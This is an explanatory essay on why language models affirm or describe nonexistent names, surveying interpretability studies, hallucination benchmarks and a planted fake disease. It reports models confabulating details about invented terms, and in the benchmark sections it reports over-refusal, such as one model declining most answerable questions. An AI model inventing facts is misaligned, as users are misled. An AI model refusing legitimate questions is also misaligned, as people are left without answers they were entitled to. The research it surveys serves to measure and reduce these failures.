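People may use both kinds of cue at different times. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) found that familiarity affects the judgment early, while accessibility matters later, and mostly when the question is familiar. On this view, people quickly dismiss unfamiliar questions but search their memory further when a question seems familiar. Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, note that earlier studies disagree on whether the accuracy of the fragments people recall affects the feeling of knowing.

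### Saying "I don't know" quickly

Most people asked for the phone number of Woody Allen's parents say at once that they have no idea, without searching their memory. In 1981, Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey found that people can be slower to say "I don't know" when they have learned that a fact is unknown than when they have learned nothing about it. *Knowing That You Don't Know* reports six later experiments with short stories. In some conditions, readers were again faster to say they didn't know when the story didn't mention a point than when it stated that nobody knew the answer. Their speed was also related to how familiar the question seemed.

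People may reject a question quickly when nothing about it seems familiar, rather than simply look up what they know. This would explain why they are slower to say "I don't know" after reading a story that says nobody knows the answer. The story makes the question familiar, so they have to work out what it said before they can answer. A familiar name may get in the way of a model's correct "I don't know" for the same reason.

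People can also infer that something is false from not remembering it. In one interview, researchers asked a man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He was sure that he had not, because he would not have forgotten it. A model could use the same inference to recognize some nonexistent entities. If it knows a great deal about emoji but no specific fact about a seahorse emoji, such as its year of release, it should treat that gap as evidence that the emoji does not exist. The inference is much weaker for an obscure software package, since a model may never have read about a real one.

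### Claiming to know invented things

People often claim to be familiar with things that do not exist, which psychologists call *over-claiming*. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) turned this into a measure of personality in *The Over-Claiming Technique*. Participants rate their familiarity with a list of people, things and ideas, some of which the researchers invented. Much of the early research used a list of 150 items, according to the University of British Columbia's *The Over-Claiming Technique (OCT)*.

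The scoring uses signal detection theory. Sensitivity measures a person's knowledge, and bias towards claiming familiarity measures their tendency to make themselves look good. A person who claims to know everything on the list therefore gets no credit for the real items.

Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning reported in 2015 that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about personal finance were more likely to claim knowledge of invented financial terms such as "annualized credit". In another experiment, an easy geography quiz made people feel more expert, and they then claimed to know more places that do not exist. Vanity is probably not the only cause of such claims, because people apparently judged an unfamiliar item partly by how much they thought they knew about its field. A model could make the same mistake without any wish to impress if its internal signal for knowing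 a subject also serves as a signal for knowing a particular item.

### Looking for a recognition signal inside a model

With a language model, researchers can look for such a signal directly, though it is not easy to find. The vector at each token position has only a few thousand numbers but has to represent far more concepts than that, so the model stores them as overlapping patterns. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate, small network that untangles these patterns. It learns to rewrite each vector as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry, or *feature*, has its own direction, and adding up the directions in proportion to the entries approximately restores the original vector:

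x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the original vector, a₁ is the first entry, d₁ is its direction and b is a constant. Training penalizes the autoencoder for reconstructing the vector inaccurately and for using too many nonzero entries. Because few features are active at once, researchers can often tell what a feature represents from the text that activates it. Researchers at Anthropic used this method to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. The features for particular people and places responded to names and descriptions in many languages, and also to pictures.

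Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that show whether a model recognises a name. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two small open-weight models from Google. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the Wikidata database and asked each model for facts about them, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the cases in between. These labels are imperfect, because a model can guess a country correctly or know a song without knowing its album.

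They then recorded which features were active on the last token of each name. They scored each feature by how often it was active on known entities minus how often it was active on unknown ones. A feature active on 80 per cent of the known players and 5 per cent of the unknown ones, for example, would score 75 points. They calculated these scores separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest. This favoured general features over those active only on basketball players. They found the best *known-entity feature* and the best *unknown-entity feature* separately, after excluding any that were often active on random text.

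The best features were in the middle of the network. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The known-entity feature responded to "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

As a further check, the researchers tried the titles of 283 songs released after August 2024, which the models should not have known. The table shows how often each feature was active.

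| Feature | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The features separate these songs from familiar ones, but far from perfectly. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41 per cent of the titles activated neither feature. Gemma 2 9B apparently recognised more than a fifth of them. Some of these may not be errors, because a new song can share its title with an old one.

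The unknown entities from Wikidata were also real, so the features show whether the model has facts about a name, not whether the thing exists. A model with a perfect unknown-entity feature could answer that it has no facts about the "Turquoise Submarine", but it would need something more, such as the inference from the Nixon interview, to answer that no such song exists.

Ferrando and colleagues also considered whether the features merely reflect how predictable the tokens are, since famous names are easier to predict. Across a large sample of web text, the correlation between a feature's activity and token predictability never exceeded 0.07, so they concluded that predictability alone does not explain the features. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on only 0.6 per cent of tokens, and such a rare signal can hardly correlate strongly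 with anything measured on every token. If we treat the feature as either on or off, its correlation of 0.067 would mean that tokens that activate it are nearly 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. The unknown-entity feature in the same model had a correlation of zero, which supports the researchers' conclusion better.

### Turning the signal up and down

A feature can track recognition without affecting the answer, so Ferrando and colleagues tested for an effect by *steering* the models, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream. They put 100 questions about unknown entities of each type to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and counted how often it declined to answer for lack of information.

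Turning up the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost every time. Altering the model's parameters so that no layer could write in that feature's direction made it decline much less often than the unaltered model did. Turning up the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about "Wilson Brown", a made-up player it had previously declined to answer questions about. Turning up randomly chosen features served as a control.

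The vector added to steer the model was about twice as long as the residual stream vector, and the effect did not grow smoothly with the added vector's size. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B answered that Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model, was born in Berlin. With the unknown-entity feature added at one strength, it replied that it couldn't find any information about him, but at a somewhat higher strength it called him a professional soccer player.

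The researchers found the features in the base model, before Google had trained it to be an assistant, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Google's post-training included examples that encourage the model to decline when it lacks information. Post-training therefore seems to have connected the existing recognition features to refusal.

The signal also affects how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma 2 2B, early attention steps combine the parts of a name at its last token. Later steps, including two the researchers examined in layers 18 and 20 (counting from zero), copy facts from that token to the position where the answer will appear. They attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Turning up the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to a known name, and turning up the known-entity feature increased it.

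Asking the model directly about its knowledge worked less well. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given entity, it favoured "yes" even for unknown entities, and steering shifted these answers only a little. In Nelson and Narens's terms, monitoring detected that the name was unfamiliar, but this had little effect on control when the model had to say whether it knew the entity.

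The researchers found a different signal later in the process, just before Gemma's answer begins. They compared questions that Gemma went on to answer correctly with those it got wrong. In an older Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, one feature was more active before wrong answers. In ordinary text, this feature responds to statements that, for example, the cause of a fire is still under investigation. For a randomly chosen wrong answer and a randomly chosen right one, the feature was more active before the wrong one about 73 per cent of the time. Probes trained to flag invented entities use similar signals.

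### Claude declines by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether to answer a question about a person. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation made of features, then mapped which features strengthened or suppressed others for a given prompt. They tested the map by changing features in the original model.

Researchers tested Claude with a made-up name, Michael Batkin. When Claude was only continuing a sentence about which sport Batkin plays, it wrote "pickleball". Pretraining rewards this kind of answer because such sentences nearly always end with a sport. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

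The difference came from a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer". Features that respond to any chat between a user and the assistant activate this group, so Claude appears to be set to decline before it processes the particular question. Features for unfamiliar names also activate it, and these too seem to be active by default when a name appears.

A question about Michael Jordan activates features specific to him, which activate more general features for known entities and known answers. These suppress "can't answer", and Claude replies "basketball". A simplified version of the rule is that Claude declines when

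b + u > k

where b is the default push to decline, u is the push from an unfamiliar name and k is the suppression from known-entity and known-answer features. For Batkin, k is close to zero and Claude declines. For Jordan, k is large and Claude answers.

When the researchers turned up the known-answer features for Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they turned the same features down for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". But turning up the unfamiliar-name features did not make it decline to answer about Jordan, although the simple rule predicts that a large enough increase would. The researchers also had to change features by far more than their normal range to get clear effects, so the map probably leaves out part of the mechanism.

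The mechanism goes wrong when the name is familiar but the needed fact is missing. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude chose "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the features that were active for Michael Jordan were also active here, though more weakly. When the researchers turned these features down far enough, Claude declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

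In the simplified rule, k depends largely on how well Claude recognises Karpathy, but the question is about his papers. Developers could prevent this error by raising b, but that would only change Claude's response bias, making it more cautious. Claude's sensitivity would improve only if k depended on whether Claude knows the fact.

### Replications and limits

The best-supported finding is that unknown-entity features cause refusals. Ferrando and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture, using sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained. The best features were again in the middle layers. Turning up the unknown-entity feature increased refusals and removing its direction reduced them, but turning up the known-entity feature did not reduce them. The effects in Gemma 2 9B were similar to those in the 2B model but weaker.

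A later experiment tested a related effect in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, in English and Arabic. The researcher found 4,697 features that were active for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" but not for the same sentence about Michael Batkin, then amplified them while the model processed the Batkin sentence. Doubling their normal strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4 to 12.5 per cent, making it the most likely answer. At five times normal strength, the probability fell to 1.6 per cent and the model's output broke down. The features presumably included some that represent facts about Jordan, including his sport, so the experiment does not isolate recognition the way Ferrando and colleagues' general feature does.

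In Arabic, the same procedure worked over a narrower range of strengths. The probability of the word for "ball" rose from 18.7 to 28 per cent at normal strength but dropped to 5.2 per cent at double strength. Doubling the strength of the Eiffel Tower features, however, still worked in Arabic. The model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when it completed the Arabic sentence. Turning up the same features on an invented tower made "Dubai" more likely for that tower too, so familiarity with a name can support a wrong answer as readily as a right one.

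The experiment also did not find a small set of features responsible for recognition. Switching off all 4,697 Jordan features lowered the probability of "basketball" by 30 percentage points, but switching off the same number of random features lowered it by 29. Recognition may be spread across much of the network, or the method may have missed the features that matter. The experiment used only one small model and a handful of names, so it cannot establish how well the English findings apply to other languages. The base model was also not trained to decline, so the experiment could not test whether other models share Claude's default refusal.

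### Which human theory fits best

A model's recognition signal resembles Hart's monitor in that it comes before retrieval. In Gemma 2 2B, the signal for whether a name is familiar appears by about layer 9, well before the attention steps in layers 18 and 20 retrieve facts about the name. Koriat's theory, in which people judge whether they know something by what their memory search turns up, fits better with the later signal that predicts wrong answers.

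But a monitor of the kind Hart proposed would check for the answer itself. It would have reported that Claude's memory contained no paper by Karpathy. Claude's error looks more like the one Reder and Ritter found, in which people feel they know an answer because they know the terms of the question. It also resembles over-claiming by people who consider themselves experts in a field.

Accessibility could explain the Karpathy error too, because the model can recall a lot about deep learning from the name. Ferrando and colleagues' data cannot separate this explanation from familiarity, because the entities a model has learned many facts about are usually also the ones that appear most often in its training data. Researchers could separate the two by fine-tuning a model on invented names, with some appearing hundreds of times in bare lists and others in a few detailed biographies. The known-entity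 feature would respond more to the listed names if it tracks familiarity, and more to the names with biographies if it tracks available facts.

Reder and Ritter's result also suggests that a new name made of familiar parts should feel known, but models do not always treat such names as known. Gemma's unknown-entity feature responded to both "Turquoise Submarine" and "Wilson Brown", even though "Wilson" and "Brown" are common names. The feature can respond to the whole name because the early attention steps combine its parts. However, these are selected examples, and the results for new song titles show that the feature fails to respond to many other unknown entities. When GPT-4.1 judged invented facts from a list, it also made more false alarms as the objects and locations became more familiar. Familiar parts may therefore weaken, but not remove, a model's ability to notice a new combination.

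"Seahorse emoji" is an even harder case because it is an ordinary phrase, not a proper name. The features for unfamiliar names may not respond to it, while the model has learned so much about emoji that its known-answer features may activate. If so, the model would be wrong for the same reason as it was about Karpathy's paper: it recognises the subject and answers as though it knew the particular fact. Researchers could check this by tracing Claude's responses to questions about a seahorse emoji, a dolphin emoji and an emoji of an animal with a made-up name. If the explanation is right, known-answer features should be active for the seahorse and the dolphin but not for the made-up animal, and turning them down should make Claude less likely to say that the seahorse emoji exists.

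## How the wording of a question leads a model to assume existence

The wording of a question can suggest that something exists, whether or not the model recognises its name. "When did Unicode add the seahorse emoji?" implies that the emoji exists, because otherwise no date can be the right answer, whereas "Is there a seahorse emoji?" leaves the matter open.

A *presupposition* is something a speaker takes for granted when asking a question or making a statement. One sign of a presupposition is that it remains when the statement is negated. "The seahorse emoji is orange" and "The seahorse emoji is not orange" both presuppose that the emoji exists, and so does "Is the seahorse emoji orange?" A good answer to that question is that there is no such emoji, rather than "yes" or "no."

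People usually accept what a speaker presupposes. If a colleague says that she has to collect her sister from the station, her listeners conclude that she has a sister. The philosopher David Lewis called this *accommodation*. It rarely does harm, because most of what speakers presuppose is true. The same is probably true of the text that models learn from, where a question about when something was founded is nearly always about something real and tends to be followed by a date. Pretraining then rewards a model for supplying a date, much as it led Claude to finish a sentence about the made-up Michael Batkin with "pickleball".

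### The Moses illusion

People also accept false premises that they could have caught. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson published experiments with questions such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", although they know that Noah took the animals. In the first experiment, participants accepted the error 52 per cent of the time. That figure comes from only four misleading questions, but many later experiments have reproduced the effect.

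According to *The Moses illusion*, the best-supported explanation is that people check a question in two passes. The first is a quick check for a possible mismatch, and the second is a careful inspection that happens only if the first finds one. Moses passes the quick check because he resembles Noah. Both are Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water. If Nixon replaces Moses in the question, the illusion disappears. A similar name can also be enough. People usually accept a question about the famous line Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon, even though they know he was a jazz musician.

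In *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, Song and Schwarz printed questions in a hard-to-read font. More people then noticed the error in a misleading question, but fewer correctly answered a question without an error. The font seems to have made readers warier rather than better at telling good questions from bad ones.

A model might accept a made-up name in the same way if its parts fit together. "Battle for Wagner" sounds like the name of a battle, just as Moses sounds like someone who might have had an ark. A person who checks the Moses question carefully will remember that Noah had the ark, which contradicts the question. A model, however, has no stored fact that contradicts "Battle for Wagner". It has to detect that it has no information about such a battle and treat that as a reason to reject the question.

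### Building names for things that do not exist

To measure how often models accept such names, Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, built 62,411 of them from parts of real ones:

1. They collected real medical, scientific and legal terms, along with the names of events, places and creative works.
2. To make a new term, they replaced half the words in a real one. The replacements were either words from other terms or blends of two words. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" gave "entermolecule", which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry".
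3. To make a new event or other entity, they joined a common pattern, such as "Battle for", to rarer words from the same category, such as "Wagner".
4. They searched for each result in Dolma v1.7, a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, books and code. They tried four styles of capitalisation and discarded every name that had a match.

This left 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities. Nearly half of the names are medical. Two fluent English speakers rated a sample and found the invented terms about as plausible and specific as rare real ones, and the invented entities as plausible but less specific. Some of the invented entities have clumsy names, such as "Polish Amarante municipal election".

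A name missing from Dolma may still refer to something. The collection ends in 2023, so it lacks anything that people named later. English speakers also constantly combine words into new phrases that make sense. One of the supposedly nonexistent terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor could use the phrase for a skin reaction to the drug. A model that explained it this way would be making a reasonable guess, but Jung and Gonen would score the answer as a hallucination.

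They asked about each name in four ways:

- **Existence:** "Is there anything called X?"
- **Meaning:** "What does X refer to?"
- **Date:** "When was X first introduced?"
- **Place:** "Where did X take place?"

For some terms, they also asked why X has its name, what its advantages are, and what is most similar to it. Every question except the one asking whether X exists assumes that it does.

They define the *hallucination rate* as the share of responses that do not abstain:

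HR = (responses that do not abstain) / (all responses)

Denying that X exists counts as abstaining, so on the existence question the rate is roughly the share of names that the model affirms. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each response abstained. On a sample of 120 responses, it agreed with human judges at least as well as they agreed with one another.

### Asking whether something exists and asking what it is

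Jung and Gonen tested six open-weight models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters on the full set of names. On average, the models hallucinated on 16.2 per cent of existence questions and 33.4 per cent of meaning questions. The difference implies that they gave a meaning for at least 17.2 per cent of the names without affirming, when asked directly, that those names referred to anything real.

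Hallucination rates varied widely between models. Across all four kinds of question, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated 7.3 per cent of the time, Qwen 2.5 7B 9.1 per cent, Mistral 7B 33.9 per cent and Gemma 3 12B 73.3 per cent. Jung and Gonen also tested more models on smaller samples. The table shows hallucination rates for about a thousand invented terms.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
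| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6% | 10.9% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 30.5% | 54.6% | 32.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |

Jung and Gonen conclude that models are more likely to make things up when a question presupposes that its subject exists. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, almost never said an invented term was real when asked directly, but it named a place for nearly three quarters of the terms when the question presupposed that they existed.

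Presupposition cannot be the whole explanation. A question about a term's date presupposes the term as much as a question about its meaning, but Llama 3.1 8B gave a date for fewer than 1 per cent of the terms, while it affirmed 14 per cent of them when asked directly. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about dates and places allow fewer plausible answers. A model can often guess a meaning from the parts of a name, but the parts of "entermolecule chemistry" do not suggest a year. Questions about a term's uses or the origin of its name also allow many plausible answers, and they led to more hallucinations than questions about dates and places.

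The scoring may also understate some of the rates for dates and places. If a model replies that a term has no particular date of origin, the reply counts as an abstention, even though it implies that the term exists.

For invented events, places and works, some models hallucinated about equally often on existence and meaning questions. Llama 3.1 8B did so on 7.4 per cent of existence questions and 7.9 per cent of meaning questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 29.3 and 28.6 per cent. GPT-OSS 20B, with low reasoning, again showed a large gap, from 4.7 to 61.5 per cent. The effect of wording therefore depends on the model and the kind of name.

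A better test of presupposition would compare "What does X mean?" with "If there is such a term as X, what does it mean?", which asks for the same information without assuming that X exists. If presupposition causes the error, the second wording should reduce it substantially. If models are mainly responding to how easily they can guess a meaning from the name, the two wordings should produce similar error rates.

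### Whether the model could have known better

A model that describes a term it would have denied if asked directly seems to have information that it did not use. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a test for separating such errors from those of a model that lacks the information. They ask a question again in different words, with different instructions and with different amounts of randomness in the output, but without adding any hints. If the first answer was not correct, the question gets one of three labels:

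- **Semantic illusion:** at least one version of the question produces the correct answer. The name comes from research on the Moses illusion.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no version produces the correct answer, but at least one produces "I don't know" or a hedged reply.
- **Confabulation:** every version produces a confident wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues count semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations, but not expressed uncertainty. The labels depend on how many paraphrases the researchers try. Another paraphrase can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but not the reverse. The labels became fairly stable after about ten paraphrases.

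The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia and other factual questions. When all the instructions asked only for an answer, 62 per cent of the errors were semantic illusions, 36 per cent were confabulations and 2 per cent were expressed uncertainty. When they added one instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4 per cent and expressed uncertainty rose to 32 per cent.

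The models may still have given confident wrong answers. A single hedged reply among all the versions changes the label from confabulation to expressed uncertainty, even if the model was confidently wrong the first time. If a model first says "I don't know" and then answers correctly after a paraphrase, this counts as a semantic illusion under these rules, even though the model never made a confident error. The labels describe how a model handles a question across many attempts, so they may not fit any single reply.

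A model that answers one version of a question correctly may still get other versions wrong. For a typical semantic illusion, Gemma got 17 per cent of the paraphrases right and Llama 13 per cent.

Kim and colleagues then used the labels to evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They gave the methods only the original questions, not the paraphrases or the labels. The table gives average results for the seven methods that use a measure of the model's uncertainty.

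| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, answer-only instructions | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, "I don't know" invited | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Detected errors corrected, answer-only instructions | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Detected errors corrected, "I don't know" invited | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The clearest result is that these methods can correct some semantic illusions but hardly any confabulations. The differences in detection are less certain because the seven methods varied widely. Even so, they were best at flagging the category of replies where readers need the least help, because it already includes expressions of doubt.

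Of the 14 methods, only those that brought in outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20 per cent. Methods that read the model's internal activity detected confabulations better than those that relied on the confidence it expressed in words. A confabulation contains no words of doubt, but the model's internal activity may still show some sign that something is wrong.

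If a model answers that "entermolecule chemistry" does not exist when asked directly, but describes it when asked what it means, the error closely resembles the Moses illusion. Psychologists use a separate question to establish that someone knows the ark was Noah's, and the existence question serves the same purpose here.

By Kim and colleagues' definition, however, the error might be a confabulation rather than a semantic illusion. Their test allows only questions that mean the same thing, and "Does it exist?" does not mean the same as "What does it mean?" because it removes the presupposition of existence and offers nonexistence as a possible answer. Paraphrases such as "Define entermolecule chemistry" or "Explain the term entermolecule chemistry" would keep the presupposition. If the model confidently described the term every time, the error would be a confabulation, despite the model's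 denial when asked whether it exists.

Existence questions are also much easier to answer correctly by luck than trivia questions with hundreds of possible answers. A model with no information about whether a term exists may answer "no" on one attempt out of ten, and one correct answer is enough for the label "semantic illusion". Researchers would therefore have to compare the model's denials with its answers about real terms.

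Distinguishing a correct answer from expressed uncertainty poses a further difficulty. For an invented term, "There is no such term" is correct, while "I'm not familiar with that term" expresses uncertainty. Jung and Gonen count both as abstentions, so anyone applying the taxonomy to their results would first need to relabel them.

### Reasoning, size and specialist training

Models that reason before they answer have time for something like the second pass in the Moses illusion, but in PhantomBench they caught more invented terms than other models only when the question was about existence. GPT-OSS 20B and DeepSeek-R1 32B rarely said that invented terms were real, but they gave descriptions, dates and locations for far more of them than most of the non-reasoning models did.

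These models differ from the others in many ways besides reasoning, so the comparison is weak evidence about the cause. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison. They gathered 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. They compared two reasoning models with the non-reasoning models on which they were built. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average.

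Doubt often appeared in the reasoning text but not in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to use it to abstain. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this is a failure of control rather than monitoring. The models may fail to abstain because developers train them only on problems with a definite answer, so the training never rewards them for saying that a problem has none.

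But the 24 per cent is an average over many kinds of question, and false-premise questions may be an exception. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than its ordinary model GPT-4o on two sets of these questions, though not in general.

It is also unclear whether longer reasoning makes the problem worse. When Kirichenko and colleagues let a model reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy improved but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. In PhantomBench, however, GPT-OSS 20B hallucinated less at a medium level of reasoning than at a low one. On questions about the place of an invented term, its hallucination rate fell from 72.7 to 43.9 per cent. But at the medium level the model often ran out of tokens before answering, and Jung and Gonen left those attempts out. If it ran out most often on the names it was most likely to hallucinate about, excluding those attempts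 accounts for part of the improvement.

Larger models were not consistently better either. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination rates mostly fell as the models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose again at 32 billion. On questions about the place of invented entities, the rate fell from 33 per cent in the smallest model to 16 per cent, then rose to 43 per cent in the largest. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters.

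In PhantomBench, the larger Llama model had a wider gap between questions asking whether a term exists and questions asking what it means. The 70-billion-parameter model said that 10.9 per cent of invented terms existed, slightly fewer than the 8-billion model's 14.3 per cent, but it described a meaning for 50.9 per cent, nearly twice the smaller model's 26.4 per cent. A larger model has learned more about the parts of a name, which may make it better at inventing a plausible meaning.

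Specialist training had mixed effects on how models handled invented terms from their own field. The table gives average hallucination rates for the four main kinds of question.

| Field | General model | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90.1% | MedGemma 4B: 47.2% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 66.8% | BioMistral 7B: 76.0% |
| Law | Mistral 7B: 63.8% | SaulLM 7B: 89.7% |

The two Mistral-based specialists did worse than the general model, which resembles over-claiming by people who consider themselves experts. MedGemma did much better than Gemma, so specialist knowledge does not have to lead to over-claiming. The developers may have trained the three specialists quite differently, and training about declining to answer could matter more than training in medicine or law.

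### Caution and discrimination

A low hallucination rate may only mean that a model tends to abstain, so Jung and Gonen also asked about real things that appear at least 500 times in Dolma. Most models abstained much more often on invented names than on these common real ones, which shows that they could distinguish the two to some extent. But the three models that hallucinated least, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also abstained more than others on real things.

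*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 5,000 questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 8B was an extreme case, declining to answer 83 per cent of them. This caution probably explains much of its good result in PhantomBench.

HalluLens also tests models on nonexistent things. Bang and colleagues made 8,000 names by recombining parts of real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as "Penapis lusitanica". They used language models to generate another 1,950 names of businesses, events and products, and checked these with a web search. The prompts presuppose that the thing exists, as in "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica". The table shows how often four of the models treated the name as real, and how often they declined the Wikipedia questions.

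| Model | Recombined names accepted | Other invented names accepted | Wikipedia questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 7.8% |

All 13 models accepted the recombined names more often than the others. Latin species names have a standard form, and thousands of real species are so obscure that a model's training data could easily contain nothing about them. So, as with obscure software packages, a lack of information is weak evidence that a species does not exist.

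By a rough measure, GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama 3.1 405B at telling real things from unreal ones, while Llama was much more cautious. Llama attempted 43 per cent of the Wikipedia questions and accepted 11.5 per cent of the recombined names, which gives a d′ of about 1.0. GPT-4o attempted 96 per cent and accepted 65.9 per cent, for a d′ of about 1.3. Llama appears far more reliable if only the invented names are counted. The measure is rough because the real and invented items came from different subjects, and because a model may recognise a real thing but decline the question because it cannot recall the fact.

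Jung and Gonen also asked about real things that appear no more than 15 times in Dolma. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name. Where models abstained often on invented names, they also tended to abstain often on rare real ones, with a correlation of 0.755. The correlation between abstention on invented names and on common names was only 0.322. This could be partly because many models seldom abstain on common names, which leaves little variation to correlate.

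The researchers propose testing models with invented names in place of rare real ones, which are harder to test because few people know the right answers. The correlation supports this substitution for studying abstention, but it cannot show how accurate a model's answers about rare things are. It also fits Ferrando and colleagues' finding that Gemma's unknown-entity feature responds to real things the model has no facts about. Models seem to treat unfamiliar names in much the same way whether or not the thing exists.

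A response that correctly abstains can still contain errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 such responses and found that 23 went on to make specific claims about related things. Eleven of those 23 contained something false or nonexistent.

### How current models compare

None of the three benchmarks covers the leading models of late 2026. The models in HalluLens date from 2024, and the newest in PhantomBench from 2025. Most of the PhantomBench models are also small, so its average rates are a poor guide to what users of the best chatbots see today. Comparisons within one model, such as the gap between existence and meaning questions, are more lasting, though these too may have changed.

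Developers now test for this problem. Anthropic tests for false premises separately from factual hallucination. Its results on factual questions in general suggest that progress is uneven. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers and more wrong ones, with a slightly lower net accuracy score. The newer model therefore seems more likely to answer, rather than better at identifying which questions it can answer correctly. A model could also improve on general factual questions while still describing invented terms as if they were real.

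PhantomBench would be easy to repeat on current models because the same procedure can produce new names that are not in any model's training data. A useful version would include as many rare real names as invented ones and report d′ for each wording of the question.

### An invented disease

The names in PhantomBench have no written history, but nonexistent things can acquire one. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly caused by too much blue light, to show her students how language models absorb information. Starting in early 2024, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that haven't been peer reviewed) about it. She describes the experiment in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

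The preprints about bixonimania, an invented disease, contained many signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one paper stated that it was entirely made up. Chatbots repeated the claims anyway. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which cites reporting by Nature. Human researchers were fooled too. A peer-reviewed paper cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition.

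Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, so a presupposition may have contributed to them. But Osmanovic Thunström sometimes described only symptoms, such as pink eyelids. The chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. These questions did not presuppose the disease, so the chatbot must have taken it from the planted texts.

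How the texts reached the chatbots is less clear. Osmanovic Thunström emphasises training data collected from the web, but Copilot was part of a search engine and answered within months of the first posts. It may have found the posts by searching, in which case the model had not learned in training that the disease was real. Testing the same models with search switched off would have distinguished between the two explanations.

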